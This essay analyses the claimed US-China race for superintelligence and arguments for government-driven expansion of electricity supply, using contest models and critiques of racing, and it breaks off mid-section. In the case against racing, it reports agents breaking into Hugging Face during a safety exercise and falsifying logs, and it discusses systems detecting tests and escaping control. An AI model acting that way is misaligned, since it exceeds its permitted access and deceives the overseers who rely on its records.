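# The race for superintelligence and the state-led expansion of electricity supply

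## The claim, and why it concerns electricity

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some politicians and writers believe that the first country to build it will dominate the rest. They describe the present rivalry, mostly between the United States and China, as a race in which each state speeds up because it expects, or fears, that the other will get there first. AI systems run in data centres, and the largest draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. People who describe a race therefore often argue that governments must mobilise, which means using law, money, land or command to make the electricity supply grow faster than it would under market forces alone.

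### Where the wording comes from

The best-known version of the claim comes from Vladimir Putin, who said of artificial intelligence, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes the translation by RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster. Putin was speaking to schoolchildren at an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, and more than a million pupils were due to watch online. He made the remark after opening the event with a speech largely about competition between countries, in which he specified that he meant competitors and not enemies (Kremlin, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future*, 2017).

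Some outlets took this as a threat, but Meyer pointed out that Putin had gone on to call a monopoly in AI undesirable and had promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how as it shares its nuclear technology. According to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017), he also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones were destroyed would have to surrender. He does not mention electricity in either account. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. That is a lot of credit for one remark at a school event, although American reporters were still quoting it eight years later.

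Doug Burgum, a former software entrepreneur and former governor of North Dakota, an oil state, linked the claim to power plants. At his confirmation hearing for US Interior Secretary in January 2025, he told senators that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without "baseload", meaning plants that can run around the clock (Brown, McDermott and Dura, 2025, *Trump's interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more...*). He made the remark that drew headlines in May 2025, at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Donald Trump.

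Wegmann, in *Doug Burgum Warns Whoever Wins AI Race 'Controls The World'*, quoted Burgum as saying, "Whoever controls the manufacture of intelligence is going to control the world." The headline describes a race, which is won once, but Burgum was talking about control of manufacture, which depends on who owns the factories year after year. He meant the factories almost literally. In his account, gas and coal plants power data centres full of chips, which produce intelligence. He added that the next five years would determine the next fifty. In September 2025 he took the same message to Gastech, a gas-industry conference in Italy, where he said that "we could lose the AI arms race if we don't have enough power", according to Schonhardt and Hiar (2025), in *Burgum: Losing AI race is more dangerous than climate change*. In May 2026 he told an oil-industry audience to turn gas into electricity,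 turn the electricity into intelligence, and ship it out of North Dakota by fibre-optic cable, as News From The States' *Burgum touts AI data centers, calls Iran war 'gift to the world'* (2026) records. Both audiences had fuel to sell, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

Trump made his version of the claim during a dispute about safety. Over a weekend in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for AI development to slow down. Trump replied on his social network, Truth Social, on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, set the post among several in which Trump rejected new rules. The conservative site Townhall printed the full text in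 *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026). In it, Trump also complains of a conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers" that he says pleases only China. He gives the race as his reason for refusing regulation and does not mention power plants.

However, Trump had himself linked the race to electricity two months earlier, in July 2026, at an event for his administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies are to pay for the power their data centres need. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period," he said, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026). He also said that the country needed double its present electricity, perhaps more, that the old grid would not have been enough, and that he had encouraged the companies to build their own plants beside their data centres. He had already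 asked for a doubling of energy at Davos in early 2025, as Schonhardt and Hiar noted. The September slogan does not mention electricity, but his administration's policy as a whole links winning the race to building power plants.

### Three claims in one

Statements like these run together at least three claims, and people who defend one of them often borrow the evidence for another.

The mildest version of the claim is that a lead in AI brings benefits. Trump made it in a November 2026 post, reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*, when he wrote that states which welcomed the technology would become rich. Townhall made it too when it interpreted his slogan as a promise that the leading country would become a hub for medical research, trade and investment. Few people dispute that a strong AI industry is worth having, but the same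 is true of a strong aircraft industry, and a country with the second-best aircraft industry still has air travel. Such benefits are a matter of degree, and some of them reach the countries that are behind.

A much stronger claim is that a lead in superintelligence brings domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is by definition far more capable. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be quick, because an AI system that is good at AI research could help build a better one, which could in turn help build one better still. If so, a country slightly ahead at the start of the process might be far ahead by the end.

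A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", and he and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner have made the fullest arguments that superintelligence could confer one. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept that it could. They describe the change as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above the states, to hierarchy, in which one does. A lead allows domination only if it is big enough, and lasts long enough, for its holder to gain power over countries that have their own armies, spies and nuclear weapons.

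None of the three politicians mentioned superintelligence in the lines quoted above. Putin spoke of AI as it might develop from 2017 on, Burgum of an industry, and Trump of "AI" without qualification. Executive Order 14434, which Trump issued on 29 September 2026, confuses the vocabulary further by directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". As Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains, the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition would seem to include an ordinary spam filter. In the AI industry, the word still means systems that surpass humans at every kind of skill, a difference that The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* set out when the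 order appeared. Trump was talking about the AI of 2026 when he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that Americans had just invented "SI", a speech covered in a Ukrainian-language report by Interfax-Ukraine. The argument about domination depends on the older meaning, so a lead in "Super Intelligence" in the official American sense is not evidence for it.

The remaining claim, that more electricity brings the lead, has a weak and a strong form. Burgum stated the weak form at the Senate hearing and at Gastech: without enough power, the United States loses. This makes electricity a necessary condition. The strong form is that the country which adds the most electricity will win. It does not follow from the weak form, because that country may lack other inputs. In an interview that The Washington Times (2025) summarised, Burgum himself held that the United States had the technological advantage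 while "China is winning on electricity". If he was right on both points, the country with the lead in power in May 2025 did not have the lead in AI. Electricity may still decide the race once the leader runs out of it, but that is a forecast about which input will run short first, and it needs evidence about chips and grids.

The case for mobilisation holds only if the claims about domination and electricity are both true. If only the claim about benefits is true, a government has reason to allow power plants to be built where they pay for themselves, as it would for any growing industry, but little reason to override courts, neighbours or electricity customers to get them sooner. If superintelligence would bring domination but advanced chips are the scarce input, a crash programme of power plants would target the wrong input.

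### Why AI takes electricity

A computer chip works by switching very large numbers of tiny transistors on and off. Each switch uses a little energy, nearly all of which becomes heat, and removing that heat uses additional energy. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, and both making it and using it consist of arithmetic on those numbers.

Developers make a model by training it. The chips process an enormous body of text and other data, compare the model's output with the desired output, and slightly adjust the model's numbers, repeatedly. Thousands of chips do this together for weeks or months. Over roughly the last decade, as Rendall and colleagues note, developers have found that more data and more computing power steadily produce better systems, which is why successive models have required larger clusters of chips. Running the finished model also takes power. Each word it produces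 requires another pass through the numbers, so consumption grows with the number of users and the amount of work each user gives it. Running models matters as much to the race argument as training them. Burgum imagined the best programmers and lawyers training AI models that would then do the work of thousands, and each copy of such a model would need chips and electricity for as long as it worked.

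A cluster of 200,000 chips that draws 300 megawatts (MW) in total uses 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers, network and cooling. That is about the draw of a small electric heater. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, enough to run about 670,000 such chips. How much computing they do depends on how good the chips are, so a country with better chips gets more computing from the same gigawatt.

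### Capacity and generation

Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which electricity flows. Energy is power multiplied by time, and the usual unit for whole countries is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is 1,000 gigawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running all year comes to 8.76 TWh. Training a model on the 300 MW cluster for 100 days without a pause would use 0.72 TWh.

Installed capacity is the most power that a set of plants can supply at one moment, and generation is the electricity they produce over a period. A plant's capacity factor is the ratio of its average output to its installed capacity, and it varies widely between kinds of plant. Solar panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud. At a capacity factor of 15 percent, 100 GW of solar averages 15 GW, or about 131 TWh a year. By the arithmetic above, that would run 10 million chips, whereas a constant 100 GW would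 run 67 million.

Accounts of the race often confuse capacity with generation. In the July speech, Trump asked for double "the electricity", but IANS reported this as more than doubling the country's generation *capacity*, which is a different target. Suppose a country has 100 GW of plants that run at 45 percent of capacity on average, and so deliver 45 GW. Adding 100 GW of solar at 15 percent would double its capacity but raise its generation by a third. The same caution applies to statistics in favour of renewable energy. Schonhardt and Hiar reported that US government forecasters expected renewables to make up 81 percent of new American capacity in 2025, but their share of the electricity from that year's new plants would normally be lower.

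An average also doesn't show when the power is produced. Many data centres run day and night, and 15 GW on average from solar panels may be 60 GW at noon and none at midnight, so batteries, other plants or a grid connection must fill the gap. This is the serious reason for Burgum's preference for baseload. His critics answer that speed matters more. Jesse Jenkins, who models energy systems at Princeton, told Schonhardt and Hiar that the administration was blocking the fastest-growing and most cost-effective new sources of power. Their article also mentions a years-long backlog for new gas turbines. Jenkins was arguing from Burgum's own premise that the race depends on power, which implies that a government that wants to win should use whichever sources can supply it soonest.

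### Three positions

Much of the disagreement is about what governments can do, and political scientists have a term for that. State capacity is a government's ability to get done what it has decided: to tax, permit, coordinate, build and overcome refusals. (It has nothing to do with the capacity of power plants, except that a state with little of the one may struggle to add much of the other.)

Those who want to expand electricity supply to win the race argue that superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive advantage. They believe that electricity limits the leader, or soon will, and that governments must therefore speed up the expansion of supply. Opponents of racing, including Rendall and colleagues, argue that a race makes war more likely and could end with humans losing control of AI, whichever country leads. A third group argues that how fast a country adds electricity depends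 mainly on its state capacity, whether or not it believes it is in a race.

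## The case for building power to win

People who want governments to build power plants in order to win the race rarely set out the whole argument. Burgum begins with the fuel, while Bostrom wrote about the machine and hardly at all about its power supply. Put together and stated as strongly as possible, the argument has six premises:

1. AI systems can speed up AI research.
2. A country that is slightly ahead when this happens can therefore end up far ahead.
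3. A country that is far ahead can turn its lead into military and economic dominance.
4. A country's computing power limits how fast its AI improves.
5. Its electricity supply limits how much computing power it can run.
6. Only governments can remove the limits on electricity supply in time.

If all six are true, a government that fears domination by a rival should mobilise. It should start before anyone knows whether superintelligence is possible, because power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

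An argument that relies on a long chain of premises is fragile. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole chain about 26 percent. A defender can accept that figure and still want the power plants, because a one-in-four chance that electricity determines who dominates the world would justify a lot of spending, especially on plants that would be useful anyway. That chance is a weaker reason to take steps that are hard to reverse.

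### How a short lead could become a large one

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares two lengths of time to judge whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The first is the gap between the leading project and the runner-up, which he found was usually between a few months and a few years for important twentieth-century technologies such as nuclear weapons and satellites. The second is the "takeoff", the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts hours or days, the leader will almost certainly finish before the runner-up starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none is likely to dominate. A takeoff of months or years could end either way.

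Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quantity and quality of the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each gain adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises quickly, perhaps because researchers made the easy discoveries first, growth slows. Nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves near human level, so the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance can't settle how fast ability will grow.

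The case for mobilisation adopts Bostrom's account of how a project could gain the advantage, but assumes that a state will hold it. In his account, the "project" could also be a company, and the AI system itself could end up with the advantage if its developers lost control. Nor did Bostrom conclude that states should race; he worried that close rivals would neglect safety, and he favoured international collaboration.

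Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that better algorithms had been making AI training about 3.2 times as efficient every year. He argued that hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI system, all working as AI researchers, could fit ten years of such progress into one. If one country reached this point six months before its rival, its training efficiency would have grown by a factor of more than 300 by the time the rival got there, compared with 1.8 at the ordinary pace.

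The example assumes that the rival cannot copy the leader's work, which Aschenbrenner doubted. He thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished model and begin its own acceleration from there. If he was right, a country that builds power plants but leaves its laboratories unguarded may be paying for research that puts its rival ahead.

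### From a lead to dominance

Aschenbrenner makes the military argument in the national-security chapter of his essays, *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, had dug in, and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. If superintelligence compresses a century of military research into less than a decade, he reasons, a lead of one to three years could give as great an advantage as the coalition had.

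He believes such a lead would overcome even nuclear weapons. This is the boldest step in the argument, and many strategists would contest it. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Swarms of tiny drones might sabotage the missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. If the acceleration is very fast, he adds, a lead of a few months might be enough, because superhuman hacking could disable an opponent's forces before the leader had built any new weapons.

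Economic dominance would follow from automated labour. Once robots can do physical work, they can build more robots, and Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that the leading country's economy would grow by tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30 percent a year becomes almost 14 times as large in a decade, while one growing at 3 percent becomes about a third larger.

Aschenbrenner also presents the lead as a source of safety. He argues that a country two years ahead could stop for six months during the acceleration to check that it could control its systems, whereas a country two months ahead would not dare to. He dismisses a treaty as an alternative because each side would have too much to gain by breaking out of it and too much to fear from the other doing so. This argument supports a large lead for one side. However, if China responds to American mobilisation with its own, the result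 may be a close race, which he regards as the most dangerous outcome.

### From computing power to power plants

In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner estimated how much electricity the largest training clusters would need. He started from the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 and assumed that training runs would keep growing tenfold every two years. He expressed computing power in H100s, the Nvidia chip AI developers were then buying in bulk, and allowed 1 kilowatt for each, including cooling and networking.

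| Year | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Cost of cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | about $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions of dollars | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 TWh, about a fifth of what the United States was generating when Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Running models for customers would add to that. He roughly estimated that AI worldwide would need as much electricity in 2030 as the United States was then producing.

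Aschenbrenner expected power to run short before chips did. AI chips made up less than a tenth of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them, so its factories could switch from phone chips to AI chips. A phone chip sits idle for most of the day, while an AI chip works almost constantly, so this switch raises electricity demand steeply even if the factories make no more chips. The American grid had no comparable spare capacity, since generation had grown by barely 5 percent in ten years. However, he acknowledged that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, were limiting chip supply in the short term.

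A developer can train a model with less power by taking longer, because a cluster half the size does the same computing in twice the time. Training runs had been getting 26 to 50 percent longer every year, which eased developers' need for power, and many now last more than 100 days. Developers do not want to wait much longer than that for a model that competitors may have overtaken by the time it is finished. In *Power demands of frontier AI training*, the research institute Epoch AI therefore expects annual growth in duration to fall to between 10 and 20 percent. Any further growth in computing then has to come from bigger clusters or more efficient chips.

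This part of the argument is in tension with the acceleration described earlier. Going from 10 MW to 100 GW multiplies power by 10,000 and takes eight years. Making ten years of algorithmic progress in one year would multiply the usefulness of every chip by 100,000. If the acceleration is close to that fast, new power plants could hardly keep up, and electricity would matter mainly beforehand, by helping to decide who reaches that point first. Aschenbrenner thought that a cluster costing $100 billion or less, and drawing about 10 GW at most according to his table, would probably be enough for AGI. He kept the 100 GW cluster for training and running superintelligence, or as a fallback in case AGI proved harder than he expected. He would reply to the objection that AI researchers are programs running on chips, so a country with more chips can run more of them and test more of their ideas. That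 is plausible, but it makes 100 GW an estimate of how much power a country could use, not of the minimum it needs to win.

### The estimates against the record

The table was about right for 2024. That year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed roughly 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis, Tennessee. Meta fell below the trend, though, training its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, on about 32,000 chips.

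Companies' plans for later years have since fallen somewhat short of the table. In October 2025 OpenAI had six sites in its Stargate programme, with almost 7 GW between them, to be completed over three years. That averages a little more than 1 GW per site, the size of Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2026. In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected to use data centres of 2 GW for a single training run in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. On Aschenbrenner's curve, the largest cluster passes 2 GW in the second half of 2026 and 5 GW in the first half of 2027, so Anthropic's plans were roughly half a year behind. That is a good result for a calculation that he called "back-of-the-envelope", but no company's plans for a single site come near the 100 GW in his projection.

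Aschenbrenner's account of how the United States would supply the power has fared worse. He wanted to use natural gas, and calculated that 40 rigs could drill enough wells for a 100 GW cluster, 1,200 in all, in ten months. By his own figures for well output and plant efficiency, 1,200 wells would fuel only about 83 GW, but a few more months of drilling would close the gap. He called turbines the harder part, put the cost of 100 GW of gas plants at about $100 billion, and thought efficient plants could be ready in about two years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective by Dubach published on a personal website in 2026, says that delivery times for the largest turbines then rose to six years and that manufacturers sold out through 2027. Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with naming power as the main constraint before most of the industry did. Aschenbrenner deserves that credit, but the shortage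 turned out to be in turbine manufacturing capacity, which deregulation does little to relieve.

Aschenbrenner called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made", meaning environmental review, permits, utility regulation and the climate commitments of governments and technology companies. The claim that only governments can act in time is strongest for these barriers, because companies cannot repeal laws. It is weaker for turbine backlogs, because a government can pay for more production or decide who is served first, but cannot create turbines by passing a law.

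A government could also speed up AI development without adding power plants. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* found that a national programme that pooled the country's resources could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, developers would otherwise reach that size around the end of the decade. The national programme would cost a smaller share of the economy each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Putting the chips that American companies already own under one organisation would alone gain about a year. These results support the idea that a determined state could pull ahead, and show that expanding the electricity supply is only one way to do it.

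### The appeals to government

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, made the most explicit call for a race. In its *Recommendations* of November 2024, it asked Congress for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability", like the wartime Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that this came top of 32 recommendations. The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of almost all of a supplier's other orders. Such a rating could matter a great deal for turbines and transformers, but the recommendation set no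 target for electricity.

A year later the Commission's public priorities had changed. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that the Commission put another priority recommendation, on the race in AI and other advanced technologies, in a classified annex. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Commission still wants a Manhattan Project.

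Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) supplied the number that the Commission had left out, estimating that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. Running constantly, that capacity would use about a tenth of US electricity. Training the most advanced models would take 20 to 25 GW of it, on the assumption that a handful of companies would each want a 5 GW site. Anthropic based the total on outside forecasts, including one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which put AI's worldwide needs in 2028 at 117 GW. The United States accounted for almost half of the world's data-centre power use, and Anthropic reasoned that the country must keep pace with global growth to stay in the lead. The 50 GW is therefore partly a forecast of demand and partly a judgement about what the United States needs to stay ahead, which assumes that a country leads by keeping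 its share of data-centre power use. The forecasts were also unstable, and in 2023 one of them had put worldwide demand for 2028 at 14 to 19 GW.

Anthropic also made the best case that the government had to act soon. A gigawatt-scale data centre would take up to two years to build, so a site opening in 2028 needed permits by 2026. Utilities usually took four to six years to approve a new power plant's connection to the grid, and new transmission lines had taken more than ten years on average since 2005. In 2023 American companies built only 55 miles of high-voltage line, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s. Anthropic asked the executive branch to lease federal land for data centres, shorten environmental reviews and approve some transmission lines in place of state regulators. As a last resort, the branch could order utilities to connect sites critical to national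 security. Anthropic said none of this required new powers from Congress.

Companies can partly avoid these delays by generating power on site. Anthropic acknowledged that generators at a data centre can let it open early at partial capacity, and OpenAI was already building gas and solar plants at some of its own sites. The more electricity companies can generate on site, the less they depend on the government to speed up the grid.

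OpenAI framed its appeal as a comparison with China. *Electrons Are Destiny* (OpenAI, 2025) warned of an "Electron Gap", and Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, repeated the phrase when he wrote to the White House science office in October 2025. He wrote that China had added 429 GW of capacity in 2024, more than a third of the American grid, while the United States had added 51 GW. He proposed a national target of 100 GW a year, which would almost double the American rate. Each year's addition would be twice what Anthropic thought AI would need in total by 2028, although Lehane's target also had to cover ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old plants.

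*Electrons Are Destiny* puts the American share of worldwide electricity growth at 12 percent. That cannot be the share of new capacity, because the 51 GW the United States added would then imply a worldwide total of 425 GW, and China alone added more than that. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* correctly says that the United States added about an eighth as much capacity as China. Both figures measure capacity, and most of what China added was solar and wind, so they do not show the gap in generation.

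Both companies stood to gain from what they were asking for. OpenAI wanted tax credits extended to AI data centres, federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritise certain orders, to get turbines and transformers sooner. It had committed to $500 billion of its own data centres. Anthropic announced a $50 billion data-centre programme four months after its report, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest. He hinted at the end of his chapter on clusters that shares in Nvidia and TSMC were still underpriced, and he founded an investment firm to act on such views.

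This interest does not make the companies' figures wrong. They buy power by the gigawatt, so they know better than most how hard it is to get, and they are reliable on their own plans and delays. But they have no special knowledge of whether the country will lose a contest for world power if they don't get what they want. Amodei and Altman, who run these two companies, were also calling for slower AI development by September 2026. A company can want both plenty of electricity and a slower race, so their 2025 appeals are poor evidence for racing at full speed.

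### Why rivals match each other

Even a government that dislikes the race may feel that it has to keep up. Economists often study this kind of pressure with a contest model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to analyse lobbying. Two states, A and B, compete for a prize worth V. A spends a and B spends b, neither gets its money back, and each state's chance of winning is its share of the total. A's expected gain is therefore

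V × a/(a + b) − a.

A should keep spending as long as one more unit raises its expected prize by more than one unit, and stop where V × b/(a + b)² = 1. The same holds for B, so two equal rivals spend the same amount, and setting a = b gives a = V/4.

If V is 100, each state spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is 50 − 25 = 25. If both spent 1, their chances would be the same and each would expect to gain 49. But they cannot stay at 1 without an agreement. If B spends 1, A's best response is to spend 9, which gives it a 90 percent chance. B's best response to 9 is 21, and A's best response to 21 is just under 25. Further responses bring both closer to 25, the only level of spending at which neither state can do better by changing its own effort.

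If the prize doubles to 200, each state spends 50 and the odds are still even. In the model, the more decisive an advantage both sides believe superintelligence would bring, the more they spend, and neither improves its chances. Fear of losing raises spending just as ambition does, because V is the difference in value between winning and losing. If victory is worth 50 and defeat is worth −50, V is again 100 and each state spends 25, but each now expects to end up 25 worse off than if there had been no contest.

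In the basic model, a state that spends slightly more gets a slightly better chance of winning. The claim that a short lead becomes a large one suggests that a small difference in spending matters more than this. Tullock's general version allows for that by raising each state's spending to a power r before calculating the shares. Two equal rivals then spend rV/4 each, where V is the value of the prize. With r = 2 and V = 100, each spends 50, so together they spend the prize's entire value.

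The model omits much that matters for electricity. A state in the model can spend as much as it likes, unconstrained by courts, turbine queues or a shortage of electricians. Its spending only affects the odds of winning, whereas a real power plant supplies homes and factories whoever wins. In the model, the loser also gets no share of the benefits of AI, and haste does not make an accident more likely. The rivals act once, simultaneously, and cannot watch each other, negotiate or steal.

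The result also depends on the two rivals valuing the prize equally, which real states may not do. Suppose that A values it at 100 and B at only 50. A spends about 22 and B about 11, and A wins two times out of three. If A's speeches about ruling the world persuade B that the prize is worth 100, B raises its spending to 25 and A has to match it. A's chance of winning drops from 67 percent to 50, and its expected gain from 44 to 25.

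## The case against racing

In Tullock's contest, the worst that can happen to the rivals is that they waste money. Rendall and colleagues argue that rivals for superintelligence could lose far more, because the other side might win, the race might bring war, or the AI might escape human control. In their view, even a government that fully believes in the prize therefore has reason not to race for it.

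At most one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States. This is a weak objection to racing by itself, since China could also win if the United States held back. It is stronger if American racing makes China try harder, because the United States is ahead and has little to gain from drawing China into a race. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to start if Washington keeps insisting that the race is on.

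*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even a purely selfish state should not race, because racing makes the opponent more likely to race and its benefits may be smaller than supporters think. The paper rejects the supporters' usual view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

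War could start through misjudgement. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, and tests of it are often wrong. One side might also be unaware that hackers had already got into its systems. Both sides might therefore enter a confrontation expecting to win. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions. It might even tempt a weaker nuclear power to let AI decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state that fears its submarines and missile launchers could be destroyed may also fire early in a crisis, even if its fear is mistaken.

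Rendall and colleagues are less sure about a deliberate preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might take that risk if the other's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly. A race would also add to tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

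There is a danger of losing control because nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system has the goals its developers intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. Developers reward a system in training for what it does, and largely don't know why it does it. A system that behaves well in training may therefore behave differently elsewhere, and some systems can tell when someone is testing them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Those agents were nowhere near superintelligent, but they show that AI systems can break rules and conceal it without anyone asking them to.

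Researchers disagree about how likely this is to end in catastrophe. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Rendall and colleagues' case against racing requires only that racing increases the danger, not a precise estimate of it. A race leaves less time for alignment research, draws people and money away from it, and encourages secrecy between the countries that would have to work on it together. If several projects are close, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

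Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a large lead could stop and check its systems. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would let the United States gain such a lead. He also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises used to justify racing, but argue that these premises count against it. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then ask how such a state would respond if it saw that a rival's project would soon make the state's nuclear weapons useless.

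A rival state would see a project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence. It might judge that a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, was less dangerous than waiting. It would have to attack before the project was finished, because a superintelligence that gave a decisive advantage would leave it with no means of deterrence.

Katzke and Futerman describe three cases in which a rival might not attack. It might not understand what superintelligence means, it might not know about the project, or it might believe that it could win the race itself. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. A rival that believes it can win must be close behind, and the temptation to neglect safety is greatest in a close race. The large lead that Aschenbrenner advocates would reduce that temptation but give the rival its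 strongest reason to attack.

The remaining possibility is ignorance, which Katzke and Futerman rule out because it contradicts the premise that states are well informed. An American advocate of racing could answer that Washington has understood the stakes sooner than Beijing. But if Beijing has not understood them, it is also less likely to be racing, so the United States has less need to hurry.

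A project that survived the threat of attack would still have to control the AI it built. An AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very rapid jump in capability would give a state a decisive advantage, because other states could keep up with gradual progress, and that control is hardest during a rapid jump. If the developers kept control, they would have great power over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners. A secret, hurried project would give the public no say in who held that power, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive it.

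The argument's weak point is that a country with a reason to attack might not do so. Its leaders may not believe the forecasts, and they would have to fear retaliation. The argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a country seeking a general technological lead, as the United States has long done.

One argument against racing is that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that nobody races and will race only if it expects the other to. Reassurance can then be enough to prevent a race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is useless because each side would cheat anyway. Which dilemma applies depends on how states value the possible outcomes, and formal models can help analyze this.

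### When pausing pays

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity", also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe success. At 1, the team minds it as much as a disaster.

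If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of

μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, it is zero.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two hostile teams and μ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams' capabilities are known to everyone. A leader that can see a challenger close behind reduces its safety precautions just enough to stay ahead.

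Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, developed the idea for two states that must either race or pause. Four quantities describe their situation:

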